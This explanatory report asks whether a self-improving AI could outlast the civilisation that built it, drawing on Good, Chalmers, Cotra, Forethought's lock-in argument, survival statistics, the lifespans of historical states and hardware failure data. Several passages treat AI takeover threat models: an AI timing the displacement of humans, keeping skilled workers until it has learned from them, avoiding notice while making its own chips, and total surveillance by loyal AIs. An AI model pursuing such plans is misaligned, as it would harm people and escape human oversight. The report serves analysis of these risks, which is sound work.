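# Could a self-improving AI outlast the civilisation that built it and keep improving for millennia?

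## What it would mean for an AI to outlast its builders

An artificial intelligence (AI) outlasts its builders if it still works after the civilisation that made it has ended. Many machines could do this in a weak sense. A solar-powered calculator on a windowsill, for example, might run for years with nobody to use it. This report is about a much stronger sense, in which an AI that can improve itself, and has its own energy supply and factories, could last for thousands or even millions of years and keep improving for some or all of that time.

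Such an AI would need two different abilities: to do the research that produces better AI, and to maintain its own supply of power, machines and spare parts. The statistician I. J. Good described the first ability around 1960. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI research organisation METR, gave the second a careful definition only in January 2026.

### Improving without people

Good had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing in the Second World War, and he came to the idea through early work on artificial neural networks. Once a machine is good enough, wrote Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, people can put it to work designing an even better one, and an "explosion" follows. The version that most later writers quote came six years afterwards. In it Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine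 as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and the first such machine would be the last invention that people ever need to make. (Good added a condition that quotations often drop: the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".)

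Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues that a machine better than people at design could also design something better than itself. Suppose humans design a machine more intelligent than any human. It is then a better designer than any human, so it can design a machine beyond the best that humans can design. Since humans designed the first machine, the machine it designs can be more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to that machine in turn. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better.

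The argument leaves the size of the steps open. Each machine might beat its parent by only half as much as the parent beat its own, so that the sequence would rise for ever without passing a fixed ceiling. Chalmers also makes every step conditional on "absent defeaters", by which he means no disasters, active prevention, or lack of inclination to build the next machine. One of his examples of a disaster is a nuclear war that sets technology back. This condition is especially relevant here because an AI whose builders have just destroyed themselves may be starting from such a disaster.

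### Running without people

Good took electricity and spare parts for granted, but Cotra (2026) makes them central in *Self-sufficient AI*, a post for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She considers a whole population of AI systems together with the physical equipment behind it: the chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. The population is self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. "Indefinitely" here means until they reach hard physical limits, or the Earth's carrying capacity if they cannot leave it.

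Just to stay powered on, she says, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace the power supply, the buildings and the chips. To make more copies, they could at first use their existing hardware more efficiently, by improving their code or training smaller models to do the same job. Once those savings ran out, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct new power stations and buildings for the chips.

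Growth over many orders of magnitude would use up one source of energy or raw material after another, so the AIs would have to keep finding new ones. They would also have to cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. Cotra thinks this would take science well beyond what humans know, and that the hardware might end up as microscopic machines that are built from common elements such as carbon and oxygen and copy themselves within hours.

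Capability alone would not be enough. An AI might be able to operate robots that run a power station, but if people were still doing that job when they died, the robots might not exist. Cotra sees her definition's dependence on deployment as an advantage, since she expects companies to automate quickly once they can.

The definition is too strict for the question of lasting because it excludes a population that only replaced its losses, which could still last a very long time. It is also too loose, because a population could meet it while changing its aims beyond recognition. When Cotra describes what she expects if a plague killed everyone in 2036, she speaks of the AIs living and evolving for centuries, which is thousands of times shorter than a million years.

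Today's AI does not fully meet either condition. AI companies give their own systems a growing share of coding and research, but people still do part of that work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, her debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain the present AI population.

### How the builders might drop out

A civilisation can die of something that has nothing to do with AI. Cotra's super-plague is the simplest case because it kills the people and leaves the machines intact, whereas a nuclear war would also wreck power stations and factories. In either case nobody chooses the date, so the AI would have only the automation and spare parts that existed at the time.

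Alternatively, the AI could displace the civilisation. Good's 1965 paper opened with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. But in a 1998 biographical note, which appears in Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines. An AI that planned ahead could choose when to act, but Cotra points out that it would have to be self-sufficient before the last person died, or it would not survive either. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, describes an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient as committing a form of murder-suicide.

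Displacement does not have to mean extinction, though. Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and hold it while still relying on people for important physical work. The old civilisation would then have ended politically, but its members would still be maintaining the machines, and the AI would not yet have shown that it could keep running without them.

Finally, the builders may hand over control by choice. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) considers a world in which most of the economic and military powers agree to set up an institution that runs on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, and give it the means to defend itself. The builders could make the institution stable enough for a few decades, then use those decades to make it stable for a few centuries, and so on, so they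 would not need to get everything right at the start. Of all the ways an AI might end up on its own, this one probably gives it the best chance of lasting, since people would still be around to find and supply any missing parts and skills.

### What exactly would last

The claim that an AI still exists after ten thousand years could be true of its machines, its data or its aims, and some of these could last without the others.

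No chip would last for millennia. AI Impacts puts the working life of GPUs, the processors on which most current AI runs, at about five to seven years, so a thousand years would require between 140 and 200 complete replacements. A line of hardware could persist as living things do, with each generation building the next and some machine always running.

The files that make up a trained AI could survive in a vault long after the last processor stopped. The AI would be inactive, but a later machine could in principle load the files and resume running it. Successive generations of factories and robots might also keep operating long after the original files were lost, with other software controlling them.

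An AI's goals are harder to preserve than its files, and Forethought treats the two separately. Error correction, which stores data redundantly so that machines can find and reverse random faults, would preserve a record of what the AI was meant to aim at. But the AI that acts on the record would still have to learn about a changing world, and if its values are spread through many habits of thought, as human values seem to be, that learning may shift them, a process usually called value drift.

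Forethought gives the Bible as an example of a record that outlives the ability to apply it. The text survives, but its authors did not write down enough to show what they would have thought about the moral problems that a new technology raises, and nobody can ask them. A preserved AI mind might do better, since later generations could ask it directly.

### The arithmetic of lasting

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail, shows that lasting a million years is very different from lasting a thousand.

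The basic quantity is the hazard rate, h: the chance per year that something destroys the system or stops it for good, given that it has survived so far. If h stays the same from year to year, the chance S(t) that the system is still going after t years is

S(t) = exp(−ht).

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) defines the hazard rate as −S′(t)/S(t), the rate at which the chance of survival, S(t), is falling, divided by that chance. If the hazard rate is a constant h, integrating gives S(t) = e^(−ht). An even chance of lasting t years means S(t) = 1/2, so h = ln 2 / t, or about 0.693 divided by t. An even chance of lasting 1,000 years therefore requires a hazard of about 0.07% a year, and an even chance of lasting a million years requires about 0.00007% a year.

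| Hazard per year | Even chance of lasting | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | about 1 in 22,000 | about 1 in 10^4343 |
| 0.07% | 1,000 years | 1 in 2 | about 1 in 10^301 |
| 0.00007% | 1 million years | 99.9% | 1 in 2 |

In the middle row, an AI with an even chance of lasting a thousand years has practically no chance of lasting a million, unless its hazard falls along the way. The hazards from war, shortages of parts and corrupted data also add up. Their total has to stay below 0.00007% a year, or one fatal event every 1.4 million years on average.

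Under a constant hazard, the half-life is the median remaining life from any starting point, so a system that has already lasted ten thousand years has the same chance of surviving the next thousand as a new one. Ord (2025) explains this by way of radioactive decay in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, which fits the curve to AI agents' success on software tasks of different lengths and makes no claim about civilisations. He also notes that the span over which success is 99% likely is only about a seventieth of the span over which it is 50% likely. An AI with an even chance of lasting a million years would therefore have a 99% chance of lasting about 14,500.

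The hazard might rise over time rather than stay constant. In most animals the risk of death increases with age, although *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging* (2018) mentions the naked mole rat as a mammal whose hazard is nearly flat. A machine that wears out would also face a rising hazard, but a population of machines that renewed all its parts might keep its hazard closer to flat.

The risk of failure might also fall with age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) uses the observation that the longer a technology has been around, the longer it tends to continue. If the expected remaining life always equals the present age, an AI that has reached 1,000 years has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a million years, which is far better than 1 in 10^301. The law might not hold for machines with nobody to look after them, because people chose to keep the technologies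 it is based on.

Ord points out that uncertainty between possible hazard rates has a similar effect to a hazard rate that falls over time. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 1% a year or 0.00001% a year. The chance of lasting a million years is then about 45%, nearly all of it from the lower rate. If we instead averaged the two rates first and put 0.5% into the formula, the chance would be practically zero. So to rule out a very long life, one has to rule out the low hazard rates, not just argue that an AI would probably break down soon.

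### Lasting and improving are separate questions

The formula covers only survival, and an AI could survive without improving. Forethought is most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth because such stability is compatible with complete stagnation. An AI that had stopped learning would have fewer occasions for its goals to shift, but it might not develop the means to leave Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable.

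An AI could also improve without surviving. It could keep improving itself for five years and then stop running because nobody could make a replacement part for a power station. Cotra expects that a self-sufficient population would train much more capable successors, but her definition of self-sufficiency does not require it.

The classic argument for self-improvement suggests a short burst. In Chalmers's version, computing speed doubles after every two years of research, as the researchers experience time. If the researchers are themselves AIs running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the whole infinite series fits into four years. Chalmers notes that physical limits would stop the process at some point. But if anything like this is right, most of the improvement comes early, and the following millennia are a plateau.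 Improvement that continued for thousands of years would require slower steps or a great many of them.

The two questions affect each other. Better engineering could lower the hazard by providing safer power or quicker repairs, but every redesign could also introduce a new fault or a new goal.

Forethought argues that institutions based on AGI could pursue almost any chosen goal for millions and plausibly trillions of years, a form of what it calls lock-in. AI Impacts argues that if an AI lost its builders in an economy like today's, it would probably soon stop, because people run the power grid and make the chips. A third view is that the AI's copies would last but would not stay the same as the original, because competition among them would favour the copies that spread best, whatever the original was built to do.

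## The case that an AI could last for millions of years

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (Forethought, 2023), makes the most detailed argument that an AI could last this long. It is about an institution rather than a single machine. AI systems do all of the institution's essential work, from running power stations to commanding the army, in the service of some goal. That goal might be to keep political decisions democratic, ban certain weapons, or make sure that people go on revering a particular religion.

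The argument assumes only human-level AI (AGI), because that seems to be enough and is easier to reason about than superintelligence. It mostly concerns what well-resourced people could build if they wanted to, not whether anybody will.

### The steps of the argument, and how sure its authors are

With AGI, the founders could store their values as a mind that had spent a long time learning what they wanted. The institution could start it up whenever a hard case arose. Error correction would keep the mind's files intact. If the institution kept copies all over the world, only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

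An AI would then have to act on the stored values. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that an advanced AI has the goals its designers intended, which researchers call the alignment problem. Forethought argues that a long-lived institution would face an easier version of it, partly because human-level systems would be enough. If the institution had no competitors, it could use slow and expensive methods, such as studying the inner workings of a single system for a very long time. The founders might also accept an AI that only mostly shared their values, because the alternative is to pass the institution down through many generations of people, losing some of those values at each handover. Once the AIs were running, the institution could guard against value drift by testing them, resetting them to earlier versions and having them supervise one another.

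Finally, the institution has to defend itself. If most of the world's powers supported it, it would become what Forethought calls a dominant institution, with unchallenged military and economic power and a staff of AIs that share its goal. That should be enough to protect it for millions and perhaps trillions of years.

The values of that world would be locked in. The philosopher Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, described lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Forethought prefers a definition based on what is likely. Under it, values are locked in when only some of the original range remain and no powerful actor is likely to adopt any of the others. The difference matters for AI because an AI built to dislike a certain change might be able to make it but never do so. Forethought's definition also covers a lock-in that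 eventually ends, provided it lasts for millions of years and greatly affects the future.

The authors call their arguments about storing values and about defence "solid", but they are less sure that the AIs would stay faithful. They know of no credible objection, but they cannot show that they have found every possible source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate drift from within, and that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens. However, they say the arguments robustly support only a more cautious estimate, a probability of at least 20% that such stability is feasible. The chance that such a society will ever exist must be lower than the chance that it is feasible.

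Forethought makes three exceptions. An alien civilisation might be stronger than the institution when they first meet. Usable energy will eventually run out, as the second law of thermodynamics predicts. And an event might disrupt the whole universe. Standard cosmology predicts no such event, but a few hundred years of scientific study is a weak basis for forecasting the next trillion. Forethought thinks aliens are the most likely of the three to disrupt a lock-in, but the models it relies on put the first sighting billions of years away. So none of the exceptions should matter much over a few million years.

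### Why past states ended

No government has lasted close to a million years, so anyone arguing that an AI could has to explain what would be different. Forethought discusses four things that have brought down states.

Invasion ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, and the Spanish and their native allies conquered the Aztec empire after about a century. Neighbours can also unsettle a state without attacking it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. An institution that governed the whole world would have no neighbours to invade or unsettle it. No world government has ever existed, but for most of history nobody had the technology to run one, so its absence is weak evidence that one could never exist.

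Leaders also die, and their successors may want something else. Caplan considers this by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. An AI with backup copies in many places would not age, and an assassin could not get rid of it. But not ageing might help less than it seems to. Forethought also cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that if nobody aged, the average dictator would have held power for only about four more years before losing it some other way.

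New technology can change which values succeed. Farming brought large groups of people together and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would stop at technological maturity, when no major inventions remain. A dominant institution might be safe well before then, since it could adopt any useful invention itself, and a weak faction would need an implausibly large advantage to overtake it.

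Rebellion could also end the institution. Many coups succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside. AIs guarding the institution would do neither if they shared its goal, so rebels would be left to face a far stronger force alone.

These replies assume that the institution has no serious rival, so invasion and new technology don't threaten it, and that the AIs remain faithful, so succession and disloyal guards don't either. Forethought does not claim that its list of causes is complete, so the lifespans of past states are also useful evidence, whatever ended them.

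### What the record of past states suggests

Scheffer, van Nes, Kemp and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, used survival analysis to work out how the risk that a state would end changed with its age. They studied 324 premodern states from between 2000 BC and AD 1800, then repeated the analysis on 291 societies from Seshat, a large historical database. In both datasets, the risk rose for about two centuries and then levelled off. By contrast, a person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years (Washington State University, *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, 2023), so very few people live past 100.

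The average state lasted about two centuries. Luke Kemp, who co-wrote the study, writes in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that a separate database of historical crises gave an average of about 201 years. If the hazard is constant, an average life of 200 years means a hazard of 0.5% a year. A state with that hazard has an even chance of lasting 139 years, about 1 chance in 150 of lasting 1,000, and about 1 chance in 10^2171 of lasting a million. An even chance of lasting a million years would require a hazard about 7,000 times lower.

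The data also count against Lindy's law as a guide to institutions. The states in the study became more likely to end over their first two hundred years, and they did not become safer after that. The writer Nassim Taleb does extend the law to whole civilisations, according to *Theories and Models*, a survey of research on societal collapse.

The early rise may be an illusion, though. Wand (2024) points out in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis* that a state which collapsed within a few years may have left nothing for archaeologists to find. Historians may also have classed such a state as an uprising, as they might with the Commonwealth of England, which lasted eleven years. Most of the Seshat data come from samples taken once a century, so a short-lived state can fall between two samples.

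To see how much this could matter, Wand built a model in which states never age. The risk of collapse is constant, so lifespans follow the curve exp(−λ_s t), where λ_s is the hazard. The chance that a state of age t gets into the database is 1 − exp(−λ_p t), which is near zero for very young states and approaches one for old ones. Multiplying the two gives the pattern of lifespans that historians would see:

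f(t) ∝ exp(−λ_s t) − exp(−(λ_p + λ_s)t).

This curve rises from zero to a peak and then falls, much as the recorded lifespans do. On the 324 states, the ageing model scores better than the curve by only about 1.1 points on the Akaike information criterion, a standard measure for comparing statistical models. Wand calls that gap negligible, and it is slightly larger on the Seshat data. He claims only that missing data could produce the same pattern, not that he has refuted the original study.

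The hazard is roughly flat after the second century in both models, so which model is right makes little difference for an institution thousands of years old, but it matters more for a new one. *Cliophysics*, a study of political instability in Africa, found another pattern in some modern regimes, where the risk was high at first, then settled down, and later rose again. An AI institution that planned to become more stable over time would still have to get through its first decades.

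Whether this applies to an AI depends partly on what counts as the end of a state. The 324 states come from a collection described in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024). It counts full collapses, but also Rome's change from republic to empire and the fall of a Chinese dynasty to a coup. In such cases most of the people and farms carried on under new rulers. The record therefore measures how long a regime keeps its form, which is closer to how long an AI keeps its goals than to how long its machines keep running. An AI civilisation with the same record could run continuously but change its aims every two centuries.

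The study left out recently founded states, partly because they still exist and partly because modern states work so differently, according to Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023). If a modern democracy is too different to include, an institution staffed by AIs surely is too. But Marten Scheffer, who led the study, warns against assuming that modern societies are immune to what destabilised the old ones.

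Some of the suggested causes of ageing could also affect machines. Scheffer and his colleagues mention environmental damage and growing complexity, and an industrial civilisation of AIs might suffer from both. They also mention inequality and exploitative institutions, which are harder to imagine among AIs that all have the same goals. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist on the team, told Washington State University that droughts and other disasters are often just triggers, and that whether they cause a collapse depends on the state of the society they hit. If so, removing the triggers would not be enough to make a civilisation last.

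*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulates farming states in Europe, Asia and Africa, and gives some idea of how much of the hazard would remain without rivals. Rivals annexed about 70% of the simulated states, and the other 30% collapsed from within once their elites outnumbered the positions available to them. If the same split applied to real states, a world government that removed the danger of annexation would cut the hazard from 0.5% to about 0.15% a year. The age a state has an even chance of reaching would then rise from 139 years to about 460. More worryingly for the idea of a dominant institution, the largest simulated empires all collapsed from within, because they had almost no rivals left that could invade them.

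Lawson and Oak (2014), in *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability*, reach a similar result with a different model. Factions decide whether to accept the existing order or mount a costly rebellion, and the state is least stable when its leaders are most powerful. Lawson and Oak had no precise historical data to test this on. One could reply that an AI would have no factions if every member of its staff had the same goal.

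The argument therefore depends on the AIs remaining faithful, the step Forethought is least sure about. If they remain faithful, the history of states is much weaker evidence that the institution would collapse, because internal collapse mostly happens when people want different things. Otherwise, the institution could collapse as other states have, and it might do so unusually soon. AGI could think much faster than people, and wars and shifts of power might speed up as a result. If politics ran 100 times faster, an average lifespan of 200 years would shrink to two.

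### Asteroids, supervolcanoes and the Sun

Even a perfectly loyal staff could not prevent a natural disaster. But only a global disaster could end the institution, because many sites could each hold everything needed to rebuild it.

Ord estimated that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. That is about one in a million per year. If this were the only risk and it stayed constant, the median survival time would be about 693,000 years, with a 37% chance of lasting a million years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting ten million. A machine civilisation as vulnerable to natural disasters as ours could well last a million years, but probably not several million.

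Forethought argues that machines would be considerably less vulnerable than humans to natural risks. The main ones are asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes and, if they count as natural, pandemics that nobody engineered. A biological disease cannot infect a computer. Something like a computer virus might in principle arise by accident, but biological viruses evolve through copying errors, and error correction would almost eliminate such errors in computers.

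Asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions are dangerous to people mainly because they can throw up enough dust to block sunlight for years, killing plants and then the animals that eat them. Machines need electricity rather than crops. With nuclear power or several years of stored energy, they could keep running until the dust settled, though they would be vulnerable if they depended on solar panels. Even the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, the largest to hit the Earth in the last 100 million years, did its worldwide damage mostly through the atmosphere. A much larger object could melt the Earth's surface, and stored energy wouldn't protect machines from that. But such objects are much rarer, and future technology would probably make it possible to spot and deflect them.

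If precautions like these cut the risk from natural disasters to a tenth of Ord's figure, the median survival time would rise to about seven million years. An AI would therefore need only moderately better odds than humans to survive natural disasters for millions of years.

Ord's figure could also be too low for machines. It is an estimate of the danger to people, so it gives little weight to events, such as geomagnetic storms, that would damage equipment but mostly spare people. A disaster might also destroy the only factories that made some essential part, and the whole system could then run down even though the damage was local. Forethought avoids this problem by assuming an institution rich and careful enough to duplicate everything it needs.

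The ageing Sun imposes a much later limit. It will kill all plants, animals and other complex life on Earth in about one to two billion years, and will probably swallow the planet in seven or eight billion. An institution could last for hundreds of millions of years before the Sun threatened it. To last for trillions of years, it would have to settle other solar systems, though a few nearby ones would be enough.

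The need to move is one reason Forethought is most confident about a stagnant civilisation that lasts for millions of years on Earth. Forethought thinks a civilisation willing to give up economic growth and new technology could also avoid changes in its values quite easily. The best-supported version of the case is therefore one in which the AI lasts but stops improving.

### What happens if there is more than one AI

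If the argument so far is right, the institution would have no serious rivals. Forethought thinks it could stay in that position, because it could build as many loyal AIs as it needed. At the extreme, it could assign each person an AI to watch them all day.

At 2022 computing prices, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. This assumes that watching each person takes eight of Nvidia's A100 processors, which together rented for about $10 an hour and probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, and AGI could make the world much richer. Forethought also doubts that an institution would need to watch everybody so closely. It might be enough to stop people from building weapons of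 mass destruction or a rival power, and from leaving for parts of space that the institution did not control.

If the builders were extinct, the institution would have no people to monitor, but there might still be AIs with other goals, and they could be harder to control. A human-level supervisor might not understand what a more capable AI was doing, so the institution might have to ban any AI more capable than its own. Hacking is another uncertainty, because a highly centralised world might have weaknesses that would let a single attack cause damage everywhere.

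It is also unclear how one institution would come to be in charge. Forethought assumes an agreement among most of the world's powers. If a plague killed everybody without warning, the AIs left running would presumably come from several companies and governments, and nobody would have prepared them to govern together. Forethought also explicitly excludes from its argument the case where misaligned AI has already taken over the world.

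If several AIs of similar strength were rivals, two of the old causes of collapse would return. One AI could attack another, and new technology could favour some goals over others, for example if one AI refused to use an effective weapon and its rival did not. Even if a ruinous war came only once in 100,000 years on average, the chance of getting through a million years without one would be about 1 in 22,000.

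Rivals might still find a way to make peace last. Forethought suggests that parties with different values could jointly design AI systems to pursue a compromise, and give those systems the military power to enforce it. The parties would then no longer have to trust each other's promises, and would in effect have created a dominant institution with a mixed goal. Peace might also last if defence turns out to be much easier than attack. Forethought notes, in discussing aliens, that a territory could stay locked in if nobody could threaten it, and the same would be true of rival AIs on Earth. Technological maturity would also help, since no new invention could then upset the balance.

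Forethought also makes a statistical argument for eventual stability. If a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will probably enter one given enough time. But extinction is a stable state too. If the yearly chance of reaching a lasting order is a and the yearly chance of destruction is d, the chance that the lasting order comes first is a/(a + d). That is two in three if a is 0.1% and d is 0.05%, and one in three if the two numbers are swapped.

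A war between AIs could produce a dominant institution if one side won outright. The winner would have no rivals, but it might have lost many of the power stations and chip factories it needed to keep running.

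## The case that an AI would stop soon after its builders

AI Impacts expects that an AI that lost its builders tomorrow would soon stop, because its millions of chips would depend on a power grid and a supply chain that people run. A dominant institution, by contrast, would start out with a fully automated economy.

An AI far cleverer than any engineer might still stop, because electricity, cooling, spare parts and new chips all depend on physical work. The AI would have to take over all of that work before its supplies ran out. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, studied with two colleagues how an AI might cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he lists four abilities the AI would need to do so, and one is to keep running without human support.

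### What would fail first

Power would probably fail first. A grid works only while the supply of electricity matches demand from moment to moment. If everyone vanished today, automatic controls would keep the two balanced for a while, but nobody would deliver coal, restart a power station that had shut itself down, or clear a fallen tree from a line. The Roko Report, a newsletter, describes a scenario in which, by day thirty, the fossil-fuel stations have run out of fuel, the nuclear reactors have gone into emergency shutdown, and the dams supply power only sporadically because nobody maintains the grid. The dates are speculative, but most of the grid seems unlikely to run unattended for a year.

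An AI that controlled the grid's software could keep its data centres running longer by cutting off every house, shop and factory and saving the remaining fuel for itself. Dams and solar farms need no fuel deliveries, so a few well-chosen sites might keep going much longer than the rest. But they would still need repairs that software cannot make, such as replacing a burnt-out transformer.

Cooling could fail even while the power was on. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which pumps and fans have to carry away. The Roko Report has the first cooling systems failing after a week, in hot places such as Arizona and Singapore. Overheated servers shut down to prevent damage, so a cooling failure might stop the AI without destroying its chips. The AI could reduce the heat by running fewer chips in each building.

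The AI would also need spare parts, many of them unrelated to advanced chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 interruptions to a training job on about 32,000 GPUs at Meta. Fewer than a third were faults in the GPUs or their memory. The others included broken storage drives, network switches and cables. A data centre could therefore stop because it lacked a much simpler part, even if its GPUs still worked.

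Software already does some of the upkeep. Meta's tools can find a faulty server and take it out of the job, and *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that diagnoses broken machines in Google's data centres and has cut the downtime of its GPU machines by 18.3%. But somebody still has to open the machine and change the part. Some faults are also hard to diagnose. In the Meta job, 37 interruptions came from servers that produced wrong numbers, and engineers spent hours to days tracing each cause, eventually finding seven bad machines.

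### How long the chips would last

Measured failure rates roughly match AI Impacts's figure of five to seven years for a GPU's lifespan, although the rates depend heavily on what counts as a failure.

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* gives a failure rate of about one per 50,000 hours, or 5.7 years, for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. That figure may count interruptions rather than dead chips. When Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days, or one for every 50,700 hours that each chip ran. The news site Tom's Hardware counted only the 220 that came from GPUs or their memory and calculated a failure rate of about 9% a year. At that rate, the average chip would last about 11 years.

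A GPU can sometimes keep working after a fault. *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting AI training after a fault, cites one set of 19 large jobs in which 22.7% of failures needed only a restart on the same hardware, and a smaller study in which 73% did. However, *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in IBM's AI clusters, and many of those failures needed repair by the vendor, which an AI on its own would not have. If failed hardware never worked again, those rates would give an average life of 20 to 50 months.

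The longest good record of GPU lifetimes comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran 18,688 GPUs from 2012 to 2019. They lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, according to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation. Sean Goedecke is much more optimistic about the same machine in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*. Cold air entered Titan's cabinets from below, and in the bottom section more than 95% of the GPUs survived for three years. In the coolest positions, more than 90% survived for six. The two accounts are hard to reconcile exactly, but some of Titan's GPUs failed unusually early, and the warmer ones did worse.

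Six years is a reasonable middle figure. It is also how long cloud companies typically assumed their chips and servers would last before the AI boom, according to the South China Morning Post (2025). Suppose, then, that an AI has N₀ chips, that each has an average life of τ years, and that it can't replace any of them. If the failure rate is constant, the number still working after t years is

N(t) = N₀ exp(−t/τ).

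Setting N(t) to one gives t = τ ln N₀. For a million chips with an average life of six years, t is 6 × 13.8, or about 83 years. About 189,000 chips would still be working after ten years, and about 240 after fifty. Starting with a billion chips instead of a million would add only 41 years.

| Average chip life | Basis | Time for a million chips to fall to one |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 years | Titan's average, in *GATE* | 39 years |
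| 6 years | Middle figure | 83 years |
| 11 years | Llama 3 failures, from Tom’s Hardware | 152 years |
| 57 years | Titan's coolest GPUs, from Goedecke | about 790 years |

The last row is based on the 90% survival over six years and an assumed failure rate that never rises. Nobody has run a GPU for 57 years, and chips and the solder around them wear out, so the true figure is probably a good deal lower.

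For one chip in a million to still be working after 1,000 years, chips would have to last about 72 years on average. For one in a million to still be working after a million years, the average would have to be about 72,000 years. An AI that ran all its chips continuously would therefore have to make new ones to last for millennia. Copying its software onto the new chips would not be the bottleneck.

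The calculation assumes that every chip runs from the first day, but an AI that expected a shortage would switch most of them off and save them as spares.

### Why it would be hard to make more

AI Impacts describes the supply chain for advanced GPUs as one of the most complicated ever created. Only a few companies can do each step, and they are spread around the world, so the loss of one could hold up every later step.

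Much of what these companies know is tacit knowledge, which is not written down. Engineers learn it on the job and from one another, and other organisations have struggled to copy it. In their debate, Cotra and Lee disagree about how much it would matter. Lee imagines that everybody who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know something specific, such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong.

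An AI would be trying to relearn all this while its chips were failing. If chips lasted six years on average, a million would be down to about 36,000 after twenty years and about 1,300 after forty. The people in Lee's example would still have mines, roads and a working grid, but an AI on its own might have to restore those before it could start making chips.

Cotra gives two answers. Companies may have trained AI systems on the Taiwanese engineers' knowledge before anything happens to the engineers, since automating their work would be profitable. AI may also become good enough at learning to work out how to do the job from textbooks and experiments, doing it badly at first and then improving.

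AI Impacts accepts that an AI might manage this, but says the AI could not be confident without testing the whole chain first. Capable robot hands would not settle the matter either, because even people with good hands have to learn a trade.

How much the loss of the builders' tacit knowledge matters depends on why they are no longer involved. An AI that planned to displace them could practise beforehand, although AI Impacts points out that people would fairly easily notice an AI making its own chips. It might instead keep the skilled workers on until it had learned from them, but AI Impacts thinks this would require the cooperation of a large, scattered group, which would be harder to get than that of a few chosen people. If a sudden plague killed the builders, the AI would have had no practice and would have nobody to ask. If the builders handed over control by choice, the AI could have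 decades to practise and ask questions, and most of the argument from tacit knowledge would no longer apply.

### Cotra and Lee on when AI could manage alone

Lee does not dispute Cotra's guess that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people, but the two disagree about how long that dependence will last.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and in Planned Obsolescence she says it might arrive within five. Lee thinks twenty years is the earliest plausible date, and puts the chance of it arriving by then below 10%. His median is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

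Part of the disagreement is about why humanoid robots, which companies already make by the thousand, are not very useful yet. Cotra suspects the main reason is poor software, in which case better AI would make the existing bodies much more useful. Lee thinks the bodies, particularly the hands, are inadequate too. Robots can dance fairly easily, but to pick something up without crushing it, they must apply exactly the right amount of force. Human hands have many touch sensors to help with this.

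Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that the sensors needed to record what a human hand feels barely exist, so there is little data to train robots on. She also gave the usual reply that a robot might use different sensors, as some self-driving cars use lidar and radar to make up for what their cameras miss.

Lee is at least as worried about repairs. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need mending after a few days. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. A robot whose elbow motor wears out every week would not be worth buying. Frequent breakdowns would be an even bigger problem for an AI on its own, because the robots that did the repairs would also be breaking down.

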